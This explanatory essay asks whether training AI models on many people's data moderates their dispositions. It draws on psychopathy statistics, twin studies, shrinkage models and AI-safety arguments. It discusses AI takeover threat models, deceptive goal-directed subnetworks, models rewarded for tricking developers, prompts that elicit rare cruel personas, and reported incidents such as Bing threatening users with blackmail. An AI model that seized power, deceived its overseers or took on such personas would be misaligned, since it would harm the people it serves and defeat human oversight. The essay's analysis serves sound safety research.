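# Does training on many people's data make AI models' dispositions less extreme than learning from one person's?

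## What is compared: pooled training and learning from one source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that millions of people wrote, whereas a person learns from the experience of one life. The question is whether learning from so many people makes a model's character less extreme than a person's.

A boy whose father beats him may grow up violent himself, and maltreated children do so more often than other children. A model, by contrast, is trained on text by many people, including memoirs by beaten children, excuses by the men who beat them, court reports, parenting manuals, and a great deal of writing by people whose childhoods were uneventful. These influences may average out to something mild. Or the model may still be able to behave like the violent father, and do so when given the right prompt (the text a user gives the model).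 Or perhaps the training text hardly matters, because the company that builds the chatbot trains it further and so determines how it behaves.

### Dispositions, personas and training

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Cruelty, caution and honesty are examples, and so is rudeness if it is shown to most people on most days rather than in a single answer. Psychologists use the word in much the same sense. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) borrow from psychology the idea of underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social situations, and test language models for them.

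A persona is the character that a model expresses in its answers, and one model can express many. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how a model learns to do this. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. To continue a forum quarrel convincingly, the resulting base model has to represent the goals and tempers of the people quarrelling, so it learns to write as a vast number of different people. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and the Assistant is the default persona that users meet afterwards.

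Pooled training means training one model on many people's combined data. Pretraining is the clearest example. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support logs or one novelist's letters. Even a dataset that is tiny compared with the pretraining text can change the model's whole character.

Chance also affects the result, because each training run starts from a random number called the seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' biases come from, the seed affects fine-tuning mainly through the order in which the model sees its training examples and the starting values of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Comparing two runs that differ only in seed is the closest researchers can get to testing whether the same training would produce the same dispositions twice. Few make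 this comparison, because fine-tuning a large model even once is expensive.

### A life is not a fine-tuning dataset

"Learning from one source" covers both a human being growing up and a model being fine-tuned on a single person's emails, two situations that have little in common.

A fine-tuned model has already been trained on many other people's text before it is trained on the emails, so it is never an individual learner in the way a child is. The emails may do no more than shift which of its many possible characters it expresses. A child starts with a genome and a body, but no set of ready-made characters. Marks and colleagues think it is useful to reason about the Assistant as if it were a person, but they call the training of language models "quite unlike" human learning.

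So evidence about fine-tuning a model on one person's writing need not apply to a child's upbringing, or vice versa. If fine-tuning on a cruel man's letters produced a cruel model, that would be almost no evidence about whether cruel homes produce cruel adults. And if upbringing turned out to have only a slight effect on adult personality, that would not be reassuring about fine-tuning a model on the letters.

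### Milder, narrower or rarer

A claim that pooled training makes dispositions "less extreme" could mean that the average is milder, that the spread is narrower, or that the dangerous case is rarer. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but one can easily be true while another is false, as an invented example shows. A hundred people and three groups of a hundred models each take a callousness test scored from 0 to 10, on which a score of 9 or more counts as dangerous. Each group of models was trained in a different way. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

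| Group | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Members at 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 at 1, 24 at 3, 48 at 5, 24 at 7, 2 at 9 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Models A | 2 at 0, 24 at 2, 48 at 4, 24 at 6, 2 at 9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Models B | 2 at 1, 96 at 5, 2 at 9 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Models C | 32 at 3, 36 at 5, 32 at 7 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Models A are milder than people on average, but just as many of them are dangerous. Models B have half the spread of people, but only the scores of the harmless members are closer together. Models C match people in average and spread, but none of them is dangerous. If every model in a fourth group scored 9, the spread would be zero, but all of them would be dangerous.

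Measurements of real models also show that how often a model does something bad is separate from how bad the thing is, and that an average can hide both. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model from Mistral on Dolly, a general-purpose set of questions and answers, with the safety-related questions removed. They asked the model for hate speech and scored the toxicity of its answers from 0 to 1. The average was fairly low, around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. With a small Llama model from Meta, more rounds of fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, while the average toxicity of its answers changed less.

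"Extreme" here means far from the middle of the human distribution on a particular trait. The trait also has to be stated, because a model might be extreme in agreeableness but ordinary in its willingness to take risks.

### Spread between people, between samples, between models

"Spread" and "diversity" can refer to differences among people, among separately trained models, or among one model's answers to the same question. A single model's answers can vary because a chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance. Readers often take a study of one kind of variation as a study of another.

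Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 short dilemmas in which a user asks for advice and can take one of two courses, one of which shows a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Ten people chose a course in each dilemma. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma twenty times, and the researchers also compared single answers from ten models of different families. In both cases, the models' answers were more uniform than the people's. But comparing twenty answers from one model with the answers of ten people is odd, because one person asked the same question twenty times would also mostly give the same answer. Comparing ten different models with ten people is fairer, though the models presumably learned from many of the same web pages.

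Isolating the effect of chance requires keeping the data fixed and changing only the seed. Fraser and colleagues did this with two small models and two harmless datasets, training each model five times on each dataset and then testing every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. They tested at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always takes the likeliest word, so any difference between the five runs comes from the seed. At 0.7, differences can also come from random word choice. In the most extreme case, the small Llama model after four rounds of training on Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. That gap is noticeable but smaller than the effect of the fine-tuning itself, which made the original model substantially more harmful in every combination.

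Seeds seem to matter less in pretraining, at least for large models. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that outcomes are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models with different seeds differ in the probabilities they give to the next word. The models converged early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. If that pattern holds at the size of commercial models, training on a big enough pool of text produces much the same predictor whatever the seed.

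These results provide little evidence about rare dangerous models. Models that predict the next word similarly may still have different dispositions, and the studies include far too few training runs. If 2% of runs produced a dangerous model, a researcher who trained five models would have a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, and one who trained a hundred would still have a 13% chance. Seed studies can provide some evidence about the spread between models, but five or ten runs provide almost none about whether dangerous models are rarer.

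### How extreme people are

Psychopathy is the best-studied harmful disposition in people. It involves callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, often along with reckless or criminal behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The estimate was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women.

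These figures depend heavily on the instrument used. Most specialists treat the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised as the standard. A trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and case files, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40. Studies that used the checklist or its shorter versions found a rate of 1.2%, while those that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, found 5.4%. The rate varies even more with who is in the sample. It is 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students, and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, though the last figure comes from only three studies. On the checklist, the rate is 15.7% among male prisoners in North America and 27.8% among people convicted of homicide.

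Most of the evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues review favours treating psychopathy as a continuum, so researchers choose the cutoff above which someone counts as a "psychopath". *What is malevolence?*, an essay on harmful traits in people who might gain power, makes the same point about the Dark Factor, a broader questionnaire score for the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. About 3% of those who took the test online scored 4 or more out of 5. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Visitors to a personality website are not a random sample, and some were surely joking, but the essay argues that people are more likely to understate such wishes than to exaggerate them.

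The proportion is therefore a few in a hundred, depending on where the line is drawn. A fair comparison between models and people has to rest on behaviour rather than on answers to the same questionnaire, because Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' reports of their own values are a poor guide to what they recommend. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often advised users to act on impulse.

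### Where the human spread comes from

Twin studies complicate the idea, suggested by the boy with the violent father, that people become extreme because their lives were extreme. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, heredity probably plays a part. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Personality Genomics* and attribute 30–60% of the differences between people in personality to heredity. Growing up in the same home typically accounts for none of the differences. The remaining 40–70% is attributed to the nonshared environment, which is geneticists' term for whatever besides heredity makes members of one family differ.

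Harmful traits follow roughly the same pattern, though the estimates range more widely. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* (Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) found that psychopathic traits in 1,842 adult twins in Finland were 28–36% heritable, with 42–68% of the variation due to the nonshared environment and at most 7% due to the shared home. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) found that the starting level of callous and unemotional traits in childhood, as rated by mothers, was 76.5% heritable.

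The Finnish twins also reported how harshly their parents had treated them. Harsh parenting correlated only weakly with manipulation, erratic living and antisocial behaviour (0.17 to 0.23, or about 3–5% of the differences between people), and hardly at all with callousness.

"Nonshared environment" is a remainder category, broader than individual experience. It includes accidents, friendships and different treatment by the same parents, but also measurement error and chance. Plomin (2024), one of the two researchers who introduced the term, reports in *Nonshared environment* that thirty years of searching for the responsible events have explained 1–2% of the differences in mental health problems. Childhood maltreatment accounts for about 2%. That share can be small even if beatings greatly harm the boy who suffers them, because most people in the population were never beaten.

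Plomin suspects that much of the remainder is biological noise, and the best evidence comes from animals. The Amazon molly reproduces asexually, so researchers can raise genetically identical fish alone in identical tanks, which is about as close as biology comes to retraining a model with only the random seed changed. The fish still differed in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted their speed ten weeks later.

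People differ because of their genes and chance as well as their experiences. Training runs that share an architecture and differ only in random seed have no equivalent of genetic differences. If models turn out to vary less than people do, pooled data and the lack of genetic differences are both possible reasons.

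## The view that pooling moderates dispositions

The simplest reason to expect pooling to moderate a model's dispositions is that averages vary less than individuals. Suppose people's hostility scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About one person in 740 scores 80 or more. If people are randomly sorted into groups of 100, the standard deviation of the group averages is 10 divided by the square root of 100, which is 1. A group average of 53 or more is therefore as rare as an individual score of 80 or more, and a group average of 80 will almost certainly never occur.

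A learner that takes on a single teacher's level of hostility runs a real risk of becoming very hostile. Taking on the average of a hundred teachers almost eliminates this risk. On this view, pretraining averages over millions of teachers, so the model learns from a violent father's excuses along with everything else in the text.

Some people see the same tendency but dislike it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a "statistical centralizing tendency" in next-token prediction, the pretraining task in which a model predicts the next word or part of a word. The paper raises the concern that people who read a lot of model-written text will end up sounding alike. Someone who worries more about cruelty than about bland prose would welcome the tendency.

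The square-root rule holds only if the hundred people are independent of one another, but people who write on the internet constantly copy, quote and provoke each other. If hostility has a correlation of 0.1 between any two members of a group, the standard deviation of the group averages is 3.3 instead of 1, and adding members cannot bring it below about 3.2.

Averaging also doesn't moderate a model's dispositions if the pool is skewed. If angry people post more than calm ones, the average post is angrier than the average person, and collecting more posts only gives a more precise estimate of that angrier average. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* points to a skew of this kind, towards dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. Averaging is a good reason to expect models trained on large pools to resemble each other. Whether they are also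 moderate depends on who wrote the data and on whether a model averages its writers at all, since it might instead learn to imitate each of them separately.

### Shrinkage towards the group

A subtler version of the argument concerns what a sensible learner should believe about one person after seeing only a little of that person's behaviour. Statisticians answer by mixing the individual's own average with the group's. The weight on the individual is

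(n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

where n is the number of observations of the individual, σ is the standard deviation of one person's behaviour from occasion to occasion, and τ is the standard deviation of people's true averages. The rest of the weight goes to the group average. This pull towards the group is called shrinkage.

On the hostility scale used earlier, suppose the population average is 50, τ = 10 and σ = 20. The large σ reflects that most people are much ruder on some days than on others. One person's observed average is 80.

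| Observations | Weight on the individual | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 65 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 77 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 79.7 |

With four observations, n/σ² is 4/400, or 0.01, and 1/τ² is 1/100, also 0.01, so the individual's average and the group's average get equal weight. Luck alone would typically move an average of four observations by 10 points, as much as people typically differ from the group's average. The high score could therefore equally well come from an unusually hostile person or from four bad days, whereas luck would be an unlikely explanation for the same average over 36 days.

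Shrinkage makes extremes look much rarer than they are. If a statistician used it to estimate everybody's hostility from four observations each, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 10 for the true averages. One person in 740 averages 80 or more, but only about one in 90,000 would get an estimate that high.

When this idea is applied to a language model, the pretraining text is the population, and a prompt or a small fine-tuning dataset provides a few observations of whoever is supposed to be speaking. Pooling would moderate the model's dispositions most when it has little data on that speaker, and hardly at all when it has plenty. For example, a couple of hostile sentences should move the model part of the way towards hostility, and a long hostile transcript nearly all the way. The same should hold for digital twins, which are models given one person's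 data so that they answer as that person would.

However, a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random instead of reporting a best guess as a statistician does. In the example with four observations, the remaining uncertainty about each person also has a standard deviation of about 7. Drawing a random value from that uncertainty for every person, instead of reporting the best guess, would recover the full spread of 10, including the one in 740. So shrinkage makes a model's behaviour milder only to the extent that the model acts on its best guess about the speaker.

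### A test on an artificial language

The formula is relevant here only if neural networks behave roughly like it. Kapatsinski (2026) tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*.

The experiment used an invented language with three-word sentences. The first word is one of 110 new words, the middle word is X or Y, and the last word is A or B. Ten of the first words occur only before one of the middle words, and the remaining hundred occur only before the other. The middle word raises or lowers the odds that the last word is A, and each first word also shifts those odds by its own random amount. A first word is a bit like an individual, and the middle word is like that individual's group. A few first words are common and most are rare, as in real languages.

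Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets of 1,000 sentences for each setting. On each dataset, Kapatsinski fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, for up to 50 passes through the data, and for comparison fitted a hierarchical regression, the standard statistical method for this kind of shrinkage.

After one epoch, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all the first words in a group alike. By epoch 20, it distinguished between them. Like the regression, it relied more on the group when a first word was rare, and less when the first words in the group behaved very differently. Both effects follow from the formula, through n and τ. Both models also pooled more when a group had more first words, but the formula has no term for this effect.

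GPT-2's predictions came closest to the true probabilities at epoch 11, though the regression still did better overall. At that point, GPT-2 gave group and individual evidence similar weights to those in the regression. Its coefficients were 2.88 for group evidence and 1.41 for individual evidence, compared with 2.68 and 1.34 in the regression.

After epoch 11, more training made the predictions worse by bringing back false extremes that pooling had removed. Small samples look more extreme than the truth. If a first word occurs only once, the next choice in the data is A either 100% of the time or never. Early in training, GPT-2 gave such evidence less weight. By epoch 40 it no longer treated rare and common first words significantly differently, although some pull towards the group remained even at epoch 50.

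This is a problem for the view that pooling moderates the largest models. Their developers generally don't repeat the training text dozens of times, but Kapatsinski thinks that using so much text has a similar effect, and suspects that large models rely too heavily on rare contexts compared with people. Consistent with this, the paper cites Houghton and colleagues (2025), who found that large models reproduce the usual order of particular pairs, such as "bread and butter", without significant sensitivity to the general factors that influence word order. Kapatsinski offers another explanation, that the models may not represent some of those factors at all.

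When developers fine-tune a model on one person's messages, the small amount of data helps preserve the effect of pooling, but they often train on the same messages several times, which weakens that effect.

The experiment tested choices between two meaningless words, which are very different from dispositions. Cruelty, for example, can appear in an email, a joke or medical advice, and a model would have to treat all of these as evidence about one underlying tendency before it could shrink its estimate of that tendency. The experiment does show that a transformer can behave like a shrinkage estimator without being programmed to, and that it can stop doing so if training goes on too long.

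The toy language also made it obvious which group a first word belonged to. A letter from a violent father could be grouped with letters from fathers, letters from violent men, or all letters, and the choice matters a great deal. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025), which trains transformers to estimate many unknown averages at once, describes shrinkage as a pull towards "the nearest mode of the prior", the nearest peak in the distribution the learner expects. If violent men form a peak of their own, shrinkage would turn an unusual violent man into a typical violent man rather than a gentle one.

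### Moderate chatbots

If pooling moderates dispositions, chatbots should at least have moderate opinions, and some evidence suggests they do. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Burn-Murdoch, Financial Times, March 2026) used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics. It found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

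James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play survey respondents and computed each one's new opinion as 80% of its old opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. Rosen-Birch thinks these weights are arbitrary, because the study cited to support them measured how far models built for persuasion could shift real people. He also says the analysis ignores chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. This second criticism seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

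The complaint about the weights is more serious. Mixing a hardliner's view with almost anything else gives something less hardline, so the analysis mainly shows that chatbots are less extreme than hardliners. That is useful to know, but it covers only the average answer on political opinion. Grok came out as centre-right on average, yet UnHerd points out that it once called itself "MechaHitler". Companies with customers across the political spectrum had also post-trained all these chatbots, so the chatbots' moderation may not come from pooling many people's data.

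### Imitating people who never took over the world

Averaging and shrinkage concern typical behavior. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make an argument about the limits of behavior. Imitation learning means training a system to predict what a person would do and then having it do that. Pretraining is imitation learning from people's writing.

According to this argument, no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would go on to cause or allow human extinction. An AI system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, but imitation training rewards systems for being hard to tell apart from humans. An advanced imitator, which by assumption imitates well, would therefore very probably not do both. Anyone who thinks otherwise needs a careful argument for why training would fail in that particular way.

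This argument does not depend on pooling, since a perfect imitator of one cruel man would also never have conquered the world. The argument implies only that a model will be no more extreme than the most extreme human, so the model could still be as callous as the most callous person in its data.

In most of their paper, Cohen and Hutter answer people who think that imitators could exceed the cap. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner might pick it up instead. The best way to achieve almost any goal might begin with seizing control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, in which people mostly do not behave optimally. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing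 like taking over the world to guarantee success.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI, and acts out the role in full. Cohen and Hutter answer that the author whom the model imitates is still human. A human can write that the machine takes over the world but does not know how to do it, so the imitation would not know either. This reply implicitly concedes that the character has an extremely dangerous disposition and that only the author's ignorance keeps it harmless.

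A third worry, based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a network with a goal-directed part that imitates people perfectly during training and then pursues its own aims. Some other part of the network would have to do the actual imitating, while the goal-directed part merely approved it. Cohen and Hutter argue that this approval adds nothing useful, so training should replace the goal-directed part with something more useful or let it decay. They call this "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how the network is built.

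#### Lack of power or lack of will

Matthew Barnett raised what looks like the most damaging objection to Cohen and Hutter when a version of the paper circulated on a forum in 2024. He argued that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, which is hardly evidence that none would if they could. A good imitator with far more power than any human might do what a human with that power would do, and there are no data on how such a human would act.

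Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that few people want that much power. He argued that someone given $10 million would mostly invest it sensibly, not gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion. He added that people tend to gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' consent, assuming they could get it and spend it. He does think imitation learning is probably safe, but his reason is that he doubts it will produce systems with godlike powers.

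Barnett seems right about control. Many people in history conquered as much as they could, and it is unlikely that all of them stopped out of restraint. The claim about extinction is easier to defend. As Grilo points out, people who seek power usually want others to admire them, so they have a reason to keep others alive. Barnett is also "pretty confident" that most people would not cause extinction, though he stresses that this is extrapolation.

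Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, including radical environmentalists and jihadist terrorists. A model that imitated them would be no safer than they are. Grilo answered that such groups will not be the ones training the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate most humans, who do not want extinction. This is the simplest form of the pooling view, in which the majority outweighs the fanatics. It also implies that learning from a narrow group could be dangerous. Since the pooled data includes the fanatics' writing too, Grilo's answer works only if nothing prompts the model to imitate them in particular.

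#### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

A related mathematical argument does not depend on what humans in general would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns from a demonstrator while both act in the world. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks the demonstrator for help with the leftover probability. If it gave three possible actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it would ask for help the remaining 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also bounded when the imitator is in charge. The requests for help quickly become less frequent.

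The theorem guarantees only that an imitator will behave about as well as its demonstrator, which is little reassurance if the demonstrator is a violent man. The guarantee also does not apply to chatbots, because they do not stop to consult a demonstrator whenever they are unsure.

Today's chatbots are also not pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude systems that developers train by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious danger. Developers use reinforcement learning on all leading language models, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictive model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is unreliable when the original model is a predictor that is uncertain about the people it imitates. A chatbot built on a safe imitator is therefore not necessarily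 safe.

### Kindness as a matter of what gets rewarded

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic about the training that comes after imitation. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), he asks whether it would be worse for a person to seize control of the world with the help of AI or for an AI system to seize it. Part of his answer is that AI systems will probably be nicer than people on average.

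He argues that people fall well short of their own moral standards because of their history. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and often rewarded cruelty. Life still rewards both. Society tries to punish bad behaviour, but nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts.

Models also learn about selfishness and malevolence from their pretraining text, but developers then reward them for appearing helpful and kind, and not for selfishness. Developers can watch nearly everything a model does in training and can monitor its reasoning to some extent. They can also train a model so much that it may get more reward for good conduct than any human does in a lifetime. Davidson concedes that developers may increasingly reward very capable systems for tricking them, and that training on automated tasks may produce drives that have little to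 do with kindness.

In Davidson's argument, the pool supplies both good and bad behaviour, and the developers' rewards moderate the model's dispositions. The conclusion is similar to that of the averaging argument, but the mechanism is different. If Davidson is right, a model pretrained on a nastier pool might still turn out nice.

Davidson's evidence is mostly what current chatbots are like to deal with. In experiments collected by a reader of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37% for people. GPT-4, however, never again cooperated with an opponent who had betrayed it once. These are old models, and as the same reader says, they had nothing to lose. People who play for real money have a reason to be selfish that a chatbot lacks.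 Another reader pointed out that people also sound nicer than they act, so AI agents facing human incentives might behave much as people do.

### Better on average, worse in the tail

Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. For a takeover, he compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, and neither group is typical. He also thinks that we know much less about the values of future AI than about those of people, and that this wide uncertainty makes the bad end of the range of possible AI values worse.

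He draws this as a graph, but invented numbers can also illustrate it. Suppose we score values from bad to good, and people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Our best guess for AI is 60, but with a standard deviation of 25 because nobody really knows. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below 30 would seize power given the chance.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of a score below 30 | Average of those below 30 |
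|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AI | 60 | 25 | 12% | 18 |

AI is better on average, more likely to seize power, and worse when it does.

The two standard deviations also measure different things. The one for people measures how much existing people differ, so about 2% of them fall below 30 and the other 98% can try to stop them. The one for AI mostly measures uncertainty about how training will turn out. If a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, the 12% is closer to a 12% chance that all million copies are bad. Pooling training data does not restore the safety that people get from being different from each other.

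Davidson, however, thinks the graph is too pessimistic about AI, because a willingness to seize power depends more on whether someone respects laws, property and other people's freedom than on whether their other values are bad. If an AI system took over, that would show that training had failed to make it accept human control, but its other values might have turned out reasonably well.

He is also more pessimistic about people than a narrow bell curve would suggest. Those who seize power are likely to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and some are sadistic or vengeful, traits he thinks are less likely in AI. A dictator with total control would have less practical reason to hurt anyone, but people in power have done terrible things. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

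Much of this depends on how strange AI values could get. Davidson expects them to be recognisably human, because people and models divide the world into much the same concepts. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human data make human concepts prominent in a model, but denies that the model will therefore pursue kindness or friendship in the way people mean them. A model needs to know what "kindness" means to predict text about kind people, and also to predict text about people who exploit them. Learning from a huge pool of human writing surely gives a model the concept, but a bigger pool does not settle whether the model also becomes kind.

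## The view that pooling keeps the extremes and context selects among them

The averaging argument relies on a model blending its writers together. The rival view is that the model keeps them apart and the prompt determines which kind of writer it imitates, so pooling removes none of the extremes.

### Why prediction rewards telling writers apart

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The model's penalty is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it assigned to the actual continuation, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits.

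Suppose half the people on a forum write nine friendly posts for every hostile one, and the other half do the reverse. A model that blended them would always give a friendly post a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit per post. A model that used a person's earlier posts to identify which group they belonged to would give 90% to that group's usual kind of post, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. Training reduces this loss, so it favours the second model.

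Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten things that author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A network that averaged the authors would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article. Andreas could also identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.

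Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its neurons still tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. Liking a product is much simpler than having a character, and Andreas concedes that real models infer a text's author less cleanly than the toy network did.

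Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula. If c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the state of the speaker (emotions, beliefs, goals and so on), then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

With representative data and perfect training, a pretrained model's outputs would have the same distribution as picking a speaker who could plausibly have produced the conversation so far, then picking something that speaker would say next. This mixture keeps each kind of speaker distinct, so the average can be mild even though some of the speakers are not.

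### Two or three sentences can be enough

Suppose 99% of the writers in the pool are mild and 1% are cruel. If 20% of a cruel writer's sentences are cruel, compared with 2% of a mild writer's, a cruel writer is ten times as likely as a mild one to write a cruel sentence. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, each cruel sentence in the prompt then multiplies the odds that its writer is cruel by ten. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 10 to 99 after one cruel sentence, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three.

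| Cruel sentences in the prompt | Chance that the writer is cruel | Chance that the next sentence is cruel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 91% | 18% |
| 4 | 99% | 20% |

Every row uses the same pool, in which 2.2% of sentences are cruel. But after four cruel sentences, the model writes cruel sentences at nine times that rate. Its rate can't exceed 20%, the cruel writers' own rate. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on this sort of cap.

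The same rule produces shrinkage when it is applied to a different population. The hostility example assumed that people fall along a single bell curve, so evidence moves the estimate smoothly. If people come in separate types, the estimate jumps from one type to the other. Real people are probably closer to the bell curve, since most evidence on psychopathy favours a continuum. Characters in text may be more clustered into types, because fiction is full of stock villains.

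A disposition's rarity in the training data gives little protection against a determined user. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, describes a model as a weighted sum of its authors' styles. It cites a result by Wolf and colleagues that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any component of such a sum. In the example, even a type that made up one writer in a million would reach a 50% probability after six cruel sentences.

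### From simulators to the persona selection model

Much early writing on AI safety was about whether to build agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model is instead a simulator, separate from the characters it produces. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounted the argument in January 2023.

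*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this view using the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way, as a range of possible roles that narrows as the conversation goes on. The conversation can also override the developers' intended role. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them.

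On this account, a base model can produce both cruel and kind characters. Cruelty, as a stable tendency, belongs to those characters, so it makes little sense to ask how cruel the model itself is.

Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model was published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do not claim these ideas as original. They add a fuller account of post-training. After pretraining, a model has a distribution over characters, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on an example, which pairs an input with an answer, raises the weight of the hypotheses that predict that answer to that input and lowers the weight of those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of a conversation can change which Assistant appears.

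The effect of an example therefore depends on what kind of person would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code makes all three traits more likely in the model. If the user asked for insecure code, giving the same answer is only following instructions, and training on it does not make the model broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues compare training on requested insecure code to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Harmless data can have surprising effects for the same reason. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

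There is some evidence that post-training works with characters the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

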